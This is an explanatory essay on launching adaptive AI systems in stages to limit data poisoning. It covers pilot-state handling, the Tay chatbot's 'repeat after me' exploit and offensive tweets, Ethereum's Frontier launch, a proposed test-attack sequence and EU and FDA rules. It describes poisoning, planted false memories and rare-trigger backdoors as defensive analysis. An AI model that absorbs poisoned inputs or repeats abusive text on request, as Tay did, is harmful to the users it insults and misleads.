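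A pilot without any attacks is weak evidence that the system is safe. An attacker who earns 1 dollar per user has no reason to spend 250 dollars on fake accounts to reach 100 people, and may wait for the full release. But if the operator plans to keep what the system learns during the pilot, attackers have a reason to join early and avoid drawing attention.

### What happens to the pilot's state

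The operator can keep the pilot's state, discard it, or replay the saved inputs through stricter checks.

Keeping what the system learned in the pilot preserves both the honest users' contributions and the attackers'. Suppose the first-come pilot ends with 100 honest and 100 false inputs, and the other 9,900 honest people then join. In a plain average, the attackers' share falls to 1 percent, the same as if everyone had joined at once. But suppose the inputs are purchases, and the attackers all bought a product that no honest person would choose unprompted. If later customers give half their weight to popularity, the earlier formula gives the product about 7 percent of purchases after everyone has joined. If later customers only copy earlier ones, its expected share stays at half.

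Some systems would carry the attackers' influence forward more directly. If a reputation network made its pilot members the pre-trusted founders, half of those founders would be attackers. An agent would keep each planted memory as a separate entry, along with any copies it had made while working.

Discarding the state removes all of this, but the full release then starts empty, with many more users. The operator keeps what its staff learned, such as which bugs to fix and which accounts behaved suspiciously. To discard the state completely, the operator has to find everything the pilot changed. For example, wiping an assistant's memory does not change a model that the developer has already trained on the pilot's conversations.

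Replaying the inputs through stricter checks is a compromise, because it can remove many false inputs but lose some honest ones. If the checks accept 90 of the 100 honest inputs and 20 of the 100 false ones, the attackers' share of the inputs falls from 50 to 18 percent. Replaying works only if the operator saved the original inputs, and it misses the indirect effects of the attack. For example, honest clicks on a book that fake ratings had put on the front page should pass any check for fakes. The operator could avoid some of this by showing books in random order to part of the pilot group and replaying only those users' clicks.

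### How much did Tay learn?

People often cite Microsoft's chatbot Tay as a warning about letting a new system learn from the public, but accounts of its failure disagree about how much it learned. Microsoft adapted Tay from XiaoIce, its earlier and successful chatbot in China, according to *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (2020). Peter Lee, a Microsoft vice-president, wrote in an apology two days after the launch that the company had also studied Tay with varied groups of users before inviting the wider public. He said Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked the kind that occurred.

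Tay could have produced its offensive tweets by repeating a user's words on request, by copying from the text that Microsoft trained it on before launch, or by learning from users after launch. Only the last is poisoning of a newly launched system.

There is good evidence that Tay repeated users' statements. Fortune (2016) reported that Microsoft had designed it to do this, like some chatbots since the 1990s, and that the repetition was at least part of the problem. Anyone could type "repeat after me" followed by a slur, and Tay would post it.

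In *TayAndYou*, Smerity blames the original training data for much of the rest of Tay's output. One seemingly witty reply duplicated a tweet from a month earlier, and Smerity argues that most of the replies that drew attention were near-exact copies of older text. On this view, Tay may not have learned anything from its conversations. MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues attacks on AI systems, gives the opposite account. According to its entry on Tay, users exploited the "repeat after me" function to skew the data Tay was learning from, and Tay then used the same language unprompted with innocent users.

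Neither account settles the matter, because Smerity was judging from outside and shows few examples, and MITRE's entry is a short summary without figures. Microsoft's first statement said that "as it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate", but the company had also promoted learning as Tay's main attraction, advertising that it got smarter the more people chatted with it. Tay posted more than 96,000 tweets in a day, and none of these accounts sorts them by origin. Repetition clearly explains some of the worst tweets, but it is unknown how many, if any, Tay learned.

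This matters for staging because each cause needs a different limit. Switching off learning would have stopped only the learned tweets. To stop the repeated ones, Microsoft would have had to remove the repeat function or stop Tay from posting in public. Preventing the copied ones would have required better checks on the training data. Admitting fewer users would have reduced offensive tweets of every kind without fixing any of the causes.

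Tay reappeared on 30 March 2016, a week after its launch, and misbehaved again, so Microsoft took it offline for good. *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* describes the relaunch as the release of a patched version, but Microsoft told reporters at the time that it had switched Tay on by accident during testing. If that is right, we can learn little about the patch from the second failure, but it shows why a test copy should have no way to reach the public.

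### Ethereum's first release

The launch of Ethereum, a blockchain that runs programs called smart contracts, is a well-documented example of enabling a network's functions in stages, though Ethereum is not an AI system. Anyone could join its first release, Frontier, in July 2015, but nobody could make a payment for the first few days.

Every Ethereum transaction uses "gas", a measure of computing work, and each block of transactions has a gas limit. *Frontier is coming* (Tual, 2015) announced that the first version of the software would fix this limit at 5,000. The simplest payment needs 21,000, so no payment could fit. Meanwhile, miners could start their machines and other users could install the software without rushing. Like Bitcoin at the time, Ethereum gave miners influence in proportion to their computing power, so honest miners could add computing power before there were any payments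 to attack. CoiledCoin, which an attacker overpowered within days of its launch, had no comparable protection.

A software update then let the limit rise towards about 3.1 million, by at most one part in 1,024 per block. After $b$ blocks it could be no higher than

$$5{,}000\left(1+\frac{1}{1024}\right)^{b}$$

which takes about 1,470 blocks to reach 21,000. At about 15 seconds per block, that is six hours, the minimum that Tual gives in *The Thawing Frontier* (2015). Reaching the full target would take at least 28 hours.

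The actual speed depended on how many miners installed the update, and the team said it could not guarantee when the first payments would be possible, according to the Ethereum Foundation's *Ethereum Protocol Update 1* (2015). The next stage therefore began when enough of the network was ready, rather than on a fixed date. The team had taken a similar approach to the launch itself, which Gupta's *Getting to the Frontier* (2015) described as "a security-driven not a schedule-driven process".

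Frontier also had an emergency stop. Four members of the team each controlled a switch, and if any two of them flipped theirs, the official software would stop mining and tell users to update. This gave a few people a lot of power, so the team planned it only for the first stage. The team removed the switches in the next release, Homestead, according to CoinDesk's *Ethereum Blockchain Project Launches First Production Release*.

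The team handled the state from its earlier test network very differently from Frontier's. It encouraged people to flood the test network with transactions and paid rewards for various achievements. A separate programme paid for reports of security bugs, including one that let a user take money from someone by sending them a negative payment. This stress did no lasting harm because the team discarded the test network's records. Tual's *Final Steps* (2015) told users to delete their old copy of the blockchain and create new keys. The new network started with the balances people had bought in an earlier public sale. To start it, users also needed a number that nobody could predict, so nobody could get a head start.

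Gupta's original plan would have erased most of Frontier's state too, keeping only account balances at the move to Homestead. Until then, miners would have earned 10 percent of the normal rate, and the team would have checked and recorded the blockchain's state every 24 hours. By July the team had decided these precautions were unnecessary, so Frontier's records carried over into Homestead. The earliest miners, who had the fewest competitors, kept what they had earned.

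Wilcke (2016), in *Homestead Release*, reports that Ethereum launched smoothly and that the team and community solved two later bugs that affected the network's ability to agree on a single record. Wilcke was a member of the team, and his account is favourable. It is reasonable to think that the slow start helped, but we can't tell how much from one successful launch with no unrestricted launch of Ethereum to compare it with.

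The restrictions also couldn't protect what people built later. In June 2016, about three months after the move to Homestead, an attacker exploited a flaw in The DAO, an investment fund made of smart contracts. The attacker took about 3.6 million ether, then worth roughly 50 million dollars. The fund hadn't existed during Frontier, when there was also far less money to steal.

### A launch sequence with conditions

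The evidence on poisoning suggests launching an adaptive AI system in stages. The operator would turn on learning before granting the system wide powers, and would use measurements rather than set dates to decide when to start each stage. Nobody appears to have tested this proposal against an ordinary launch of the same system.

At first, the system would collect inputs without learning from them. The invoice assistant would work from a fixed set of checked memories while the operator saved incoming emails and their sources. Because inputs can't change its behaviour yet, a large audience adds no risk of poisoning, though the operator may still want a small one in case of other flaws. This stage ends when the saved inputs include enough honest material on each sensitive topic to outweigh what the attacker is expected to send. If a system averages its inputs and the attacker can send 1,000,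 the operator needs 9,000 honest inputs to keep the attacker's share to 10 percent. A fixed six-week trial would collect 8,400 at 200 a day, but only 840 at 20 a day.

Next, a separate copy would learn from the saved inputs and from new ones, while users kept using the fixed version. The operator would add its own test attacks to the copy's inputs and measure how much they changed its behaviour. The rollout would continue only when an attack of the expected size changed the copy's behaviour by less than the stated limit on every sensitive topic. This stage takes extra computing time and, like any test on a copy, can't reveal feedback loops.

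The learned state would then start to affect real users, but only in ways that the operator can reverse. The assistant might use its new memories to draft payments that an employee has to approve. A random group of users would keep the fixed version, so the operator could see whether the learning version was drifting because of its own earlier outputs. To finish this stage, the operator would have to show that it can remove a false memory it planted itself, since otherwise it probably couldn't remove an attacker's. It would plant a harmless one, let the assistant work with it for a few weeks, and then remove it and everything derived from it without losing more than a small, stated share of legitimate memories.

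The system would get wider powers only after that, preferably one at a time and with a cap on the value at risk. The assistant might pay known suppliers up to 100 dollars before it could pay larger sums or change a supplier's bank details. The operator would repeat the earlier tests after moving to a new memory system or launching in another language, because either change can reopen the cold-start window.

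The sequence has some serious weaknesses:

- Some topics may never attract enough honest inputs to meet the first condition. The operator could leave learning switched off for those, but the assistant would then be least adaptive with the suppliers it knows least about.
- More honest data does little against a backdoor with a rare trigger, and test attacks will find only the triggers that someone thinks to try.
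- A patient attacker, like the one behind the XZ Utils backdoor, can behave well through every stage.
- A product that doesn't adapt for its first few months may lose its users to one that does.

The closest experimental evidence comes from Al Mallah and colleagues, who tested monitoring participants before removing any and found that a moderate wait worked best. But their server kept learning from all participants during the wait, so the experiment did not test observing without learning.

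### What the rules require

The EU and the United States both have rules for AI systems that change after sale, but neither set specifically covers the first weeks after launch.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or serve as medical devices. A typical shop's recommender would fall outside it. The text, on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, includes two requirements relevant to poisoning. If a system keeps learning after sale, its developer must "eliminate or reduce as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs will influence its later inputs. The system must also be able to withstand outsiders who exploit its vulnerabilities, with measures against data poisoning where appropriate.

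These requirements apply throughout a system's life, including at launch, but don't single out the launch. It is less clear how they apply to the attacks described here. The article defines data poisoning as manipulation of the training data set, which doesn't obviously cover a memory that an agent stores without any training. Its broader requirement concerns "unauthorised third parties", but a customer who leaves a false rating may well be authorised to leave ratings. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) also identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in the article.

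Article 15 doesn't apply yet. An amending regulation, reproduced in the non-profit Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as job screening and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Most systems on the market by then will be covered only if their design later changes significantly. The same regulation requires each member state to have at least one "regulatory sandbox" running by August 2027. In a sandbox, a company can develop and test an AI system for a limited time before release, under a plan agreed with the authorities. The plan may include testing in real-world conditions.

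The Act's treatment of updates comes closer to a staged rollout. A high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Changes from continued learning don't count as one if the provider determined them in advance and had them assessed before sale, as the European Commission's *Recital 128* explains. A provider therefore has to decide before launch what the system may learn to do differently.

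The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes a similar approach to medical devices. Under non-binding guidance it finalised in December 2024, a manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" when it applies to sell a device. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. A manufacturer could include the conditions from the launch sequence in its plan, such as switching on learning only after test attacks on a copy have failed.

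Planning changes in advance has limits. Schnurr (2026) points out in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* that providers can choose how broadly to define the first assessment, and that this choice determines who has to reassess the system later. The EU was still preparing its guidelines on substantial modification when he wrote in June 2026.

He also describes a hypothetical hospital where one AI system scores patients' risk before surgery and another, from a different company, uses those scores to set its alarms after surgery. The first company releases a planned update that makes the scores more accurate for elderly patients. The alarm system may perform worse, although nobody has changed it, because its developer tested it with the old scores. Staging each system separately could miss this problem, so the hospital would need to test the update on connected copies of both systems.
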